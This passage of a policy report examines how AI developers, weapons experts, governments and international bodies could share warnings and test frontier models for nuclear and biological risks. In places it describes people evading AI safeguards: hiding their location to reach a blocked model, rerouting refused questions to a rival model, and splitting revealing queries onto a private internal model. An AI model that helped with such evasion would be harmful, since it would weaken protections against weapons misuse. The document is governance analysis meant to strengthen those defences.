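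Experts also disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could determine from Anthropic's report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The published evidence supports Koblentz. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

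The researchers' efforts to hide are weaker evidence of their purpose than they seem. Anyone in a blocked country has to disguise their location to use Claude, and another expert told Gounder that the researchers could be legitimate scientists who wanted the same tools as their American colleagues. To judge the purpose of the work, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications and funding, their institution's affiliations, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Intelligence agencies are more likely than Anthropic to have evidence of a weapons programme.

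Suppose that 1,000 researchers in blocked countries use a model covertly and ten of them work on weapons. The company cannot tell them apart, so each has a one-in-100 chance of being a real concern. An agency has intelligence pointing to 15 of the 1,000 and is right about five. If the agency shares this intelligence, the company can start with those 15 people, of whom one in three is a real concern. It would still miss the other five weapons researchers and would investigate ten innocent scientists, so a match is grounds for a closer look but not proof.

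An agency could try this on a list Anthropic already has. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Warnings between companies

When one company blocks a user, the user can switch to another, as the reseller platform did automatically. In March 2025, members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn one another. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants.

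They can share three kinds of information: weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with nuclear or biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, such as improving a test or a filter. These limits help companies comply with competition law, since a company can tell a rival about a new way around its filters without discussing prices or products.

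According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The Forum has also used the shared information to prepare guidance and test data on biology questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The update reports concrete improvements in safety, but does not give the number of warnings exchanged or describe a case in which one member's warning helped another stop a biological threat.

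The agreement also leaves out important developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, and as of May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. Anthropic did not name the competitor whose model received the redirected questions, so it is unclear whether a warning through the Forum would have reached that company.

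The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report, and that a vague duty would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to comply with it, but the number of banned accounts suggests they are right that a vague one would produce too many reports. A law could require reports only when a company's own investigators had found a serious biological concern, which would exclude nearly all bans.

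### Who would receive the warning

In July 2026 the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, security firms and operators such as banks and utilities will use it to coordinate, while engineers from industry and government decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle also includes developers of open-source models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

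A second body, a centre where companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI security, is taking longer to develop. The administration's AI Action Plan called for it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that the centre was still in development in February 2026 and, like the first, would deal with cyber threats.

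A developer with a biological warning has no such obvious place to send it, and there may be fewer specialists to read it. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staffing cuts early in President Trump's second term depleted that expertise, and that by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again.

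An agency that receives a report may also fail to act on it. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, a rule could require an agency to open an inquiry within two days if two developers report the same institute within a month. Without such a rule, the agency might consider each report too weak to act on.

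### What a biological head start would involve

When Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, it gave selected companies and agencies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply when it imposed its export controls two months later.

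SecureBio expects that a model will also become dangerously capable in biology, and thinks improvising a response would be riskier then. A cyber model can exploit a flaw directly, but biological harm also depends on laboratory work, so a model's danger is likely to grow gradually, without a clear threshold for officials to act.

SecureBio wants independent biological tests of any model the government buys or uses, with legal protection for developers that submit models and fix what the testers find. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared between models, and a national rule that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. These measures would help officials notice dangerous capabilities and limit access to them, but defenders would still need a useful way to spend the time available.

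OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how the company offers its Rosalind models to trusted laboratories, health agencies and other organisations for work on treatments, diagnostic tests and early warning of outbreaks. But it acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems, which a better model cannot replace.

| Defence | What early access could speed up | What would still take time |
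|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Finding the flaw and writing the repair | Installing it on every affected system |
| DNA synthesis screening | Finding designs that current screening misses | Getting every seller and machine maker to update |
| Disease detection | Designing tests and spotting unusual patterns | Collecting samples, equipping laboratories and training staff |
| Vaccines and drugs | Choosing promising candidates | Clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery |

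Engineers can test a software patch on a computer and copy it at almost no cost, but vaccine makers have to show that a vaccine is safe and effective in people and then produce millions of doses. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

The COVID-19 vaccine developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Mythos could identify a specific flaw in a program, but a model that can help design pathogens may make many different threats possible, and nobody would know which to vaccinate against. It might therefore be better to start with defences that work against many diseases. OpenAI's plan mentions better respirators, cleaner indoor air and sequencing of samples to look for a wide range of pathogens. Detection needs work in any case, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use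 the pandemic to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems.

DNA synthesis screening is the biological defense that comes closest to being patchable, because much of it is software. The Bipartisan Commission considers the current method increasingly inadequate, citing the Microsoft researchers' AI-designed sequences, which most commercial screening programs failed to detect. A developer with a new model could privately show the companies that write screening software what their programs miss. Those companies might fix the programs quickly, but a buyer could still order DNA from a seller that had not installed the update or did not screen at all. The developer would also have to choose the recipients carefully, since a list of designs that evade screening would be very useful to an attacker.

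Attackers face delays too. If a group needs six months of laboratory work after it gets good advice, defenders also have those six months to prepare, provided they start when the developer first sees the capability rather than when the group succeeds.

### What open-weight models change

A head start ends when a comparable open-weight model appears. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither estimate is specific to biology, where the gap could be shorter or longer.

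Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January and an open-weight model matches it three to seven months later, between April and August. A vaccine programme that began on 1 January and moved as fast as the COVID-19 programmes would finish in December. Even if the developer had warned defenders three months before release, the vaccine would not be ready until September. Updated DNA screening and stocks of respirators might be ready in time.

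Developers of open-weight models lose most of their ability to give or use warnings. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that when people can run a powerful model on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what they use it for. If an agency told the developer of a closed model that a group was stuck on a certain step, the developer could add a filter the same day, but an open-weight developer could use that information only to test its next model.

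Developers of closed models may also see less of what a user is doing. In a case involving conventional weapons, Anthropic found that a defence researcher in China was using Claude alongside a model the researcher hosted on an internal network. Someone working this way could send Claude only the harmless questions and put the revealing ones to the internal model.

Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The tax would give developers a reason to add protections or limit access before release. But it would require a reliable measure of danger, and the disagreements over biological testing suggest that one won't be available soon. The tax would also have to apply to developers in China, and a country that wanted its models to spread could refuse to collect it.

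Weapons experts can test open-weight models without permission, but they can't see how other people use them, so evidence of misuse would have to come from a source other than users' conversations with the models. A person who plans an attack with a private copy may still need to order DNA or equipment. The seller could be the first to notice something wrong, and would also need a way to warn the government.

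## Forums and shared bodies that could join the two groups

Most contact between AI developers and weapons experts is bilateral. Anthropic works with the NNSA, OpenAI works with Los Alamos, and each company hires its own virologists. Each arrangement has its own contract and confidentiality rules, so lessons from one may never reach the others. Several organisations have set up or proposed wider forums.

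### The Asilomar Process

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) brought more than 100 people to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. They came from frontier developers, US national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and research institutes, according to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gave the keynote speech. George C. Lee II, an alumnus of Middlebury, the centre's parent institution, funded the event. The centre names no AI company as a funder.

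The programme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) lists Richard Johnson of OpenAI on a panel with Patricia Falcone, a senior science official at Lawrence Livermore. The panel was about how to stop states and other groups from using AI to acquire nuclear and biological weapons.

In June, the conference secretariat, five researchers linked to the centre, published seven principles:

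1. AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers to using nuclear or biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and the stability of relations between nuclear powers.
4. Developers must help to anticipate and govern the risks their models create.
5. Anyone using AI to monitor or verify nuclear and biological activities must do so responsibly and ethically.
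6. AI governance must include countries around the world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The secretariat adopted the nonbinding principles in its own name, drawing on the participants' discussions. The document therefore doesn't show whether anyone from OpenAI or Livermore agrees with them.

The fourth principle is the most relevant to the governance gap. Berke and colleagues want developers to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks increase. They call AI companies "geopolitical actors" and argue that their legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing human extinction. Legislation to that effect would go well beyond current law.

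As written, though, the principle is easy to satisfy. A developer could test a new model, find a worrying jump in its virology scores, file the results and release the model the next day, and it would still have assessed the capability before release. The principle doesn't require it to show anyone the results, consult a weapons expert or wait for an answer. The call for stronger oversight is more demanding, but the principle doesn't specify who decides that the risks have increased.

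Since then, Shaw and colleagues have reported that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they don't name, endorse the need for a continuing process. Endorsing more meetings commits a company to much less than accepting limits on its models. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. The organisers want to reach firms and investors who don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

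A developer that releases a model every three months will release four between the two conferences. The standing forum that Herzog and colleagues called for does not exist yet. The conference may still have helped a little, because a safety engineer who met a Livermore scientist in April now knows whom to call about a strange result, although they lose that contact if either changes jobs.

### Training and exchanging staff

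The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator teaches nuclear specialists how AI works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a programme for people with about seven to ten years' experience or more, who keep their jobs while they take part. They spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI researchers demonstrate models and explain how they test them, then attend monthly online seminars and work on small group projects. A $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York pays for the programme, which works out to about $15,400 for each member of the first group.

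More than 100 people applied for the 26 places in the first cohort of the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists members from organisations including the NNSA, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, NATO and the staff of the US Joint Chiefs. Several could use what they learn immediately. But none of the 26 works for an AI company, so the programme teaches nuclear policy specialists about AI without teaching AI developers about nuclear security. It also concentrates on AI inside nuclear forces, such as early warning systems, and less on whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

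Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* (2026), written after the group's week in the Bay Area, urges AI innovators and nuclear policymakers to build shared literacy. That would require some AI engineers to visit nuclear experts in turn. A national laboratory could host them for an unclassified week on how past weapons programmes failed and why outsiders often misjudge which steps are hard.

Longer exchanges would teach more. A laboratory scientist who spent six months at a developer would see how quickly its models change and how its staff make decisions. But the scientist couldn't reveal Restricted Data to colleagues there, and the company might offer a permanent job at a higher salary. If the scientist accepted, the laboratory would lose one of the few people able to judge the company's next model. A guaranteed post to return to and a one-year ban on joining the host company would reduce that risk.

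### A forum for people who test biology

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts to discuss AI and biology. Members include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind and James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. More than 40 people have signed the forum's statement on biosecurity risks, including Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. NTI lists the signatories' employers only to identify them, so Gopal's signature does not commit Anthropic.

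In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a more specialised working group for people who run biological tests in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) limits members to discussing information that is already lawfully public and bars them from sharing exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory advice. Members may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and NTI doesn't publish their names.

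The group can still help explain why tests disagree. Suppose a company scores its model at 48 on a virology test, just below the company's threshold of 50, while a government laboratory gets 56 from the same model. The laboratory may have set the model's reasoning effort to "max" while the company set it to "high". Testers don't always report this setting. The group plans a common reporting template that would show such differences.

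It also plans an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to a decision about safeguards or release. The organisers then work out whether participants disagree about the evidence, who might misuse the model, or how much risk to accept. Nobody identified the source of the disagreement when Esvelt and Google's biologists reached opposite conclusions about the same conversations.

The group will not certify models, audit companies or make release decisions for its members. These limits allow testers from four jurisdictions to talk, but they also prevent the group from judging an unreleased model.

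### Auditors that developers pay but do not choose

Private auditors could have the access and authority that these forums lack. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* develops a proposal by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would define safety outcomes and license private firms to pursue them. Developers would have to pay for audits and red-teaming, and the licensed firms could impose requirements and fines. The guaranteed demand would attract investment in testing, and private firms could offer higher salaries than a government agency can.

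Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave high ratings to many products that later failed. An AI auditor paid by the companies it audits could face the same temptation to be lenient. If it has three clients that each pay $10 million a year, a harsh finding about one of them could cost it a third of its income.

The Belfer Center proposes requiring developers to fund the system without letting them choose or directly pay their auditors. The three clients could pay $30 million into a common fund, and the government could assign the audits. An auditor's income would then not depend on how harsh or lenient its findings were.

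The Center also wants high pay for the auditors' staff and limits on staff joining companies they have audited. These limits could be stricter than intended. If the government rotated auditors among five large developers, the limits would soon bar an experienced auditor from working at any of them. That protects independence, but a young machine learning researcher might refuse the job. A ban of a year or two would be easier to accept than a permanent one.

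Licensed auditors would still know little about secret threats unless the government gave them security clearances. If every audit were expensive, small developers would suffer most, so the Center would scale the requirements to a model's abilities and risks.

It also considers compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would charge careful developers less, and because their skill is in pricing risk, fewer of their staff would move to and from AI companies. But insurers price fire risk from records of thousands of fires, and there have been too few biological attacks to price that risk the same way, so they would need weapons experts too.

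In Europe, a regulator already pays specialists directly, so the developer doesn't control the fee. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will supply the European Commission with tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it will spend three years on the biological part. But SecureBio also helped Anthropic develop tests for Mythos Preview, so a regulator and a company it regulates rely on the same small organisation.

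### What earlier bodies could decide

The organisers of the 2026 conference chose Asilomar because of a meeting there in 1975. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms had asked colleagues to pause some experiments until they understood the dangers. The 1975 meeting's attendees, about 140 people and most of them scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait.

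The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA had no power to enforce its recommendations. They gained force in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Companies that took no NIH money had no legal duty to follow the guidelines. Frontier AI developers resemble those companies because they pay for their own research. The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is a better precedent for preventing accidents than deliberate misuse.

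The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War as private individuals, who could offer their governments ideas but not make decisions for them. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a few such stations in principle, but the governments still couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, though historians can't easily separate its influence on Cold War treaties from other causes.

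The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created in 2004, had a formal role, but it too could only advise. In 2011 it reviewed two papers about bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets, and recommended that the journals leave out important details. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions and receiving a classified briefing, the board supported publishing both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

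By the time the board saw the papers, the scientists had finished the experiments and written up the methods, so the board could debate only how much to reveal. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. A panel on AI would face similar problems if it received a model a week before release or let the developer choose which experts it heard.

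JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances that has advised the US government since 1960, comes closest to a permanent panel with access to secrets. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on how plutonium ages and concluded that most types of plutonium core in US warheads would last at least 100 years. The government published a short unclassified summary of the classified study. JASON shows that cleared outsiders can review the laboratories and give the public a usable answer. But it depends on government contracts, and when the Pentagon ended one in 2019, JASON nearly closed before the NNSA stepped in.

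### Why no form does everything

The table compares what five types of forum or shared body would need to influence a decision about a new model. The last two are proposals, so their entries describe what they could achieve if designed well.

| Form | Early access to models | Secret threat knowledge | Independence from developers | Speed | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference (Asilomar Process) | None | None | Fairly high | About a year between meetings | None |
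| Training (Carnegie accelerator) | Demonstrations | Some members have it but cannot share it | High | Ten months for the first group | None |
| Specialist forum (NTI) | None | None | Mixed, as some members work for developers | Months | None |
| Licensed auditors | Yes, if the law requires it | Only with clearances | High if developers cannot choose them | Weeks | Requirements and fines |
| Permanent joint panel | Yes, by agreement | Yes | Moderate | Weeks | Advice that a developer must answer |

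These qualities conflict. If a body that relies on developers to volunteer their models gained the power to block a release, some developers would stop volunteering. A law could compel them, but a body that can impose penalties has to allow appeals, and appeals take time. Members with access to classified information can give better advice, but they depend on the government for their clearances.

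Each requirement also shrinks the pool of people who could serve. Suppose 400 people know enough about nuclear or biological weapons to be useful. If 40% of them could get a clearance, half of those have no recent ties to a developer, and half of those can leave their work at short notice, 40 people are left. The weapons laboratories, the government's testing centre and the developers all want to employ them too.

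### A workable panel

A panel could avoid the worst of these conflicts by judging evidence that others collect and leaving the release decision to the company. The design below is for the United States, where most leading developers are based.

The panel would have eleven voting members, of whom four would specialize in biological threats, three in nuclear weapons and four in testing AI models. No member could own shares in a developer, and members would not take part in cases involving a developer that had paid them in the past two years. Engineers from the developer whose model was under review would explain it and challenge mistaken assumptions about it, but would leave before the vote. Rival companies would not attend, because no developer would submit an unreleased model for its competitors to inspect.

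The National Academies, which advise the government but are not part of it, could choose the members after an open call for nominations. The UN is using such a call to fill the 21 places in a new group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to Uppsala University's *Programme*. The Academies' appointees would serve staggered three-year terms so that one administration could not replace them all at once.

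All eleven would need security clearances before the first case, since getting one can take months. The nuclear specialists would need the Energy Department's Q clearance, which covers Restricted Data. The panel would hear the developer's evidence in an unclassified session, which foreign experts could attend if export rules allowed. It would then discuss classified information without the visitors. Afterwards, it would give the developer's staff a conclusion they could use, such as "strengthen the filters on this group of questions before release".

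The panel should meet only when a model's test results are clearly more concerning than those of the last model it reviewed, when there is a credible report of misuse, or when the testing centre or any three members request a meeting. Developers can no longer rule out that their best models help novices, so if that were enough to trigger a meeting, the panel would meet about almost every model. These three triggers should also apply when a company starts using a model internally, because it may never sell that model.

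A narrow trigger also keeps the work manageable. If five developers each produce four models a year and a quarter of those models trigger a review, the panel has five cases a year. At three weeks each, the reviews take 15 weeks. Reviewing all 20 models would take 60 weeks, which is more than one panel could finish in a year.

The three weeks would start when the developer hands over the model and its test results. The testing centre and laboratories could use the first two weeks to check the most doubtful results, and members would deliberate in the third. Three weeks fits within the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows for cyber tests. If the members needed longer, they would have to name the missing test that could change their minds.

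Before discussing a case, each member should write down separate answers to three questions: what the model can do, which adversary it would help, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This would stop a confident speaker from swaying everyone and show where members disagree. Suppose three of the eleven oppose a release. If all three think the model solves a step that the others consider unsolved, another test may settle the disagreement. If they accept less risk than the others, more testing won't help, and the company should know that it is making a moral choice as well as a technical one. The panel would keep a record of the dissenters' reasons, with a classified version if necessary.

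Developers above a certain size would pay for the panel through a fixed annual fee that didn't depend on its findings. A staff of 25 at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $7.5 million a year, or $1.5 million for each of five developers. The total would be three-quarters of the government testing centre's budget, but each share would be very little for a company developing frontier models. Paying three years in advance would stop a developer from withholding money after a harsh finding.

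Once a model is on sale, the panel would publish when it received the model, when it reached its finding, the vote, the general reason for any dissent, and whether the developer followed its advice. It would leave out test questions and weapons steps. If the developer was still fixing a weakness, the panel could delay publication for up to 90 days, since announcing the weakness early might invite people to exploit it.

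Each developer would promise not to release a model until the panel had reported or its deadline had passed, and to answer the panel's advice in writing. The panel would have less power than the joint consent arrangement but more than a conference. If a developer included the promise in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general might be able to enforce it.

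### How to tell whether it worked

An observer judging the panel should look first at whether developers submit their strongest models early enough for its advice to matter, because years without an incident would prove little. If the panel receives most models only a few days before release, or learns about a powerful internal model from a newspaper, companies are not making serious use of it.

Developers' responses would also help show whether the panel is useful. If no company changed anything after 20 reviews, the panel would probably be too timid or too easy to ignore. It would also add little if every review ended with the same demand for stronger filters, because companies could have applied that rule without consulting anyone.

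The testing centre could also check the panel's judgement directly by asking it to assess 20 realistic case files. Half would describe models that later trials had shown to give substantial help, and half would describe models that gave little. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence of skill. A score of 11 would suggest that the panel does little better than guessing, at least on cases like these. The files would have to describe trials unfamiliar to the members, who might otherwise remember the answers.

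Members could also predict the results of large trials before the trials finish. If they gave each of ten outcomes a 70% chance, about seven should happen. If only three did, that would suggest the members were overconfident, and the panel could check whether the AI specialists or the weapons experts had been more wrong.

### Capture, duplication and authority

Companies often want to pay the experts who would be most worth having on a panel, as they did during the Cold War. Matias (2026) reviews *Strange Stability*, a book by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson. In Wilson's account, experts gained money and power by advising the government and promoting arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private.

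Excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would avoid this but go too far, because it would rule out critics such as Esvelt. The panel could keep such people if members sat out particular cases and published all their outside income. Neither rule stops a member from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there next year, so the panel would also need a waiting period before members could join a company they had reviewed.

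Duplication is a more serious problem, since the same few specialists would have to staff another body. CAISSI and its taskforce already test models, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed research centres as outside assessors for the cyber benchmark. The Federation and the Future of Life Institute have also held their own series of meetings on AI and global risks. A panel that repeated the tests would waste people's time. It would be worth creating only if it compared evidence from several agencies, recorded disagreement and published a conclusion that officials can't quietly rewrite, which a testing centre can't easily do for itself. If Congress gave CAISSI a secure budget and protection from political pressure, the panel could be a committee within it.

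Even a permanent body can exist for years without much authority. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has existed since 2014 and depends on private money. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) reports that the commission made AI its sixteenth technology priority after a public meeting in June 2026. Its members are former senior policymakers, which may get their recommendations read, but no company has to delay a model because of those recommendations.

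The proposed panel would depend on promises that companies could break or withdraw. Requiring 90 days' public notice before withdrawal would at least prevent a developer from leaving to escape an unwelcome finding about a model it had already submitted. The government would need a law to impose obligations on a company that never joined.

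## Working across borders and with international bodies

An American panel, even one backed by law, would have no authority over what a Chinese developer releases to the rest of the world. The best open-weight models come from China and are only months behind the leading closed ones. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI.

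Most governments have little means of examining an AI model for nuclear or biological risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and few others employ anyone who could judge a model's answers about weapons design. A country with no AI developer and no weapons laboratory could still be the first to face an outbreak that a foreign model helped cause.

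### Expertise without authority

The international bodies that deal with weapons could help these countries, but governments created them to check on other governments.

| Body | What it has | What it can do about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors and legal agreements with states | Advise states on nuclear security |
| BWC Implementation Support Unit | A few staff who organise meetings and collect states' reports | Host discussions |
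| OPCW (chemical weapons) | Inspectors, laboratories and scientific advisers | Study the risks and consult companies that volunteer |

IAEA inspectors have no right to enter a data centre, because it contains no nuclear material.

The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit started with three staff in 2006, and the convention's members agreed to add a fourth in 2022. It serves nearly 190 countries but cannot investigate any of them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that biology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Earlier negotiations on verification also failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Negotiators would probably face the dispute over commercial secrets again if they asked to see an unreleased AI model.

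A more modest addition to the convention would be a scientific advisory body. In February 2024 IAP, a global network of science academies, tried out the idea by bringing 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as such a body on AI and biological weapons. The experts called for continuous monitoring of AI trends, which the convention's support unit could not do with its present staff.

The OPCW has gone furthest. It held an expert meeting with Google DeepMind, IBM and Accenture in April 2024, according to the non-governmental AiXist Consortium (2025), and a global conference with Morocco that October. Its scientific advisory board then set up a temporary working group on AI, which began work in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 experts and four subgroups, with leaders from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria (OPCW slides, 2026). It held its second meeting at a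 China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025), which the American testing centre would struggle to arrange.

The group published its final report in March 2026. According to Sofi, the group found that AI tools for modelling molecules and planning their synthesis let researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise, which could also make harmful chemicals easier to design. It also studied how AI could help the OPCW, for example by sorting through states' declarations.

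The OPCW could do useful work on that second subject. In a blog post in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne argues that existing chemical tests measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry or refuses to discuss it, but not whether it can help an analyst spot a hidden weapons programme in customs records, satellite images and other public material. The OPCW could build such a test from past cases that are already public, without any company's permission.

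But the working group took 14 months and studied AI in general, so a developer cannot use its report to decide whether to release a particular model. To advise on that, the OPCW would need companies' test results. The OPCW already inspects privately owned chemical plants, because governments agreed to those inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention and passed laws that make companies admit the inspectors. But the convention covers chemicals and the plants that handle them, not software that describes them. Governments could still pass laws requiring their own developers to send the OPCW their test results on chemical weapons, but this would achieve little unless the United States and China both did so.

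### What the NPT forbids testers to share

The NPT poses a further problem for an international team that wants to test nuclear knowledge. In Article I, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. In Article II, the other members promise not to seek or receive such help.

Suppose American, Japanese and Brazilian specialists meet to test a model on weapons design. The Americans have a question that would show whether the model has solved a real design problem, but the Japanese and Brazilian specialists would learn how to solve the problem from the answer. The Americans therefore can't use the question at the meeting, however much they trust their colleagues.

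A team drawn only from the five nuclear-weapon states would avoid much of the Article I problem, but each country's own secrecy laws would still apply. The United States has exchanged nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but it has no such agreement with China and is very unlikely to want one.

The IAEA has handled weapons secrets despite having staff from many countries. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it turned out to have documents on weapon design. The agency had specialists from nuclear-weapon states examine the documents, then sealed them before they went to the United States. An international body can therefore restrict a secret to a few of its staff, but the rest have to trust what those few report.

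Biological tests are easier to share, as long as export rules allow it and the questions aren't too hazardous to circulate.

### Comparing tests without exchanging secrets

Countries could agree on a method and each supply their own questions. They would fix how many questions to ask, how hard to try to get answers from the model, and how to score them. The scores would still be difficult to compare, because if an American laboratory scores a new model at 60% and a French one scores it at 40%, the French questions may be harder. Both laboratories could therefore test the same older model too. If it scores 45% on the American questions and 25% on the French ones, both have found a gain of 15 points without showing each other any questions. They still could not tell whether the gain came from easy steps or hard ones. A breakdown by step would show this, but it might also reveal which steps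 each government considers hard.

Alternatively, a laboratory could share only its conclusion. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied the similar problem of how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that an object was a real warhead. They built an "information barrier", a device that measures an object's radiation but shows the inspector only a red or green light. They practised with cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody learned anything about a real weapon. For monitoring AI training, Daley suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel could release its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep sensitive methods secret.

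Even a one-word verdict can reveal sensitive information. If a weapons laboratory announced that a certain open-weight model answered design questions correctly, aspiring proliferators would know which model to download. Repeated tests would reveal more, because a government that submitted ten slightly different models and got a yes or no on each could in principle distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities and begin to work out which pieces of knowledge mattered. Participants would need to keep the verdicts confidential and limit how many models each could submit.

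Countries could also divide the testing by subject. Nuclear-weapon states would test knowledge of weapons design, while others tested biology, chemistry and the theft of nuclear material. Japan and Canada, for example, have civilian nuclear operators who know how their own sites are protected. This would give countries without weapons laboratories a useful role, but more than 180 of them would have to trust five governments' results on weapons design. Two of the five, the United States and China, also want their own AI developers to outcompete foreign ones.

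American and Chinese weapons laboratories could most easily check each other's findings on open-weight models, which both can test without permission. If both found a model alarming, its maker would struggle to dismiss the finding as part of a trade dispute. Closed models would be much harder to check this way, since few American companies would give a Chinese weapons laboratory access to an unreleased model.

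### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats.

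Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about weapons. He asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Neither man's reported requests include an international body that could block a release.

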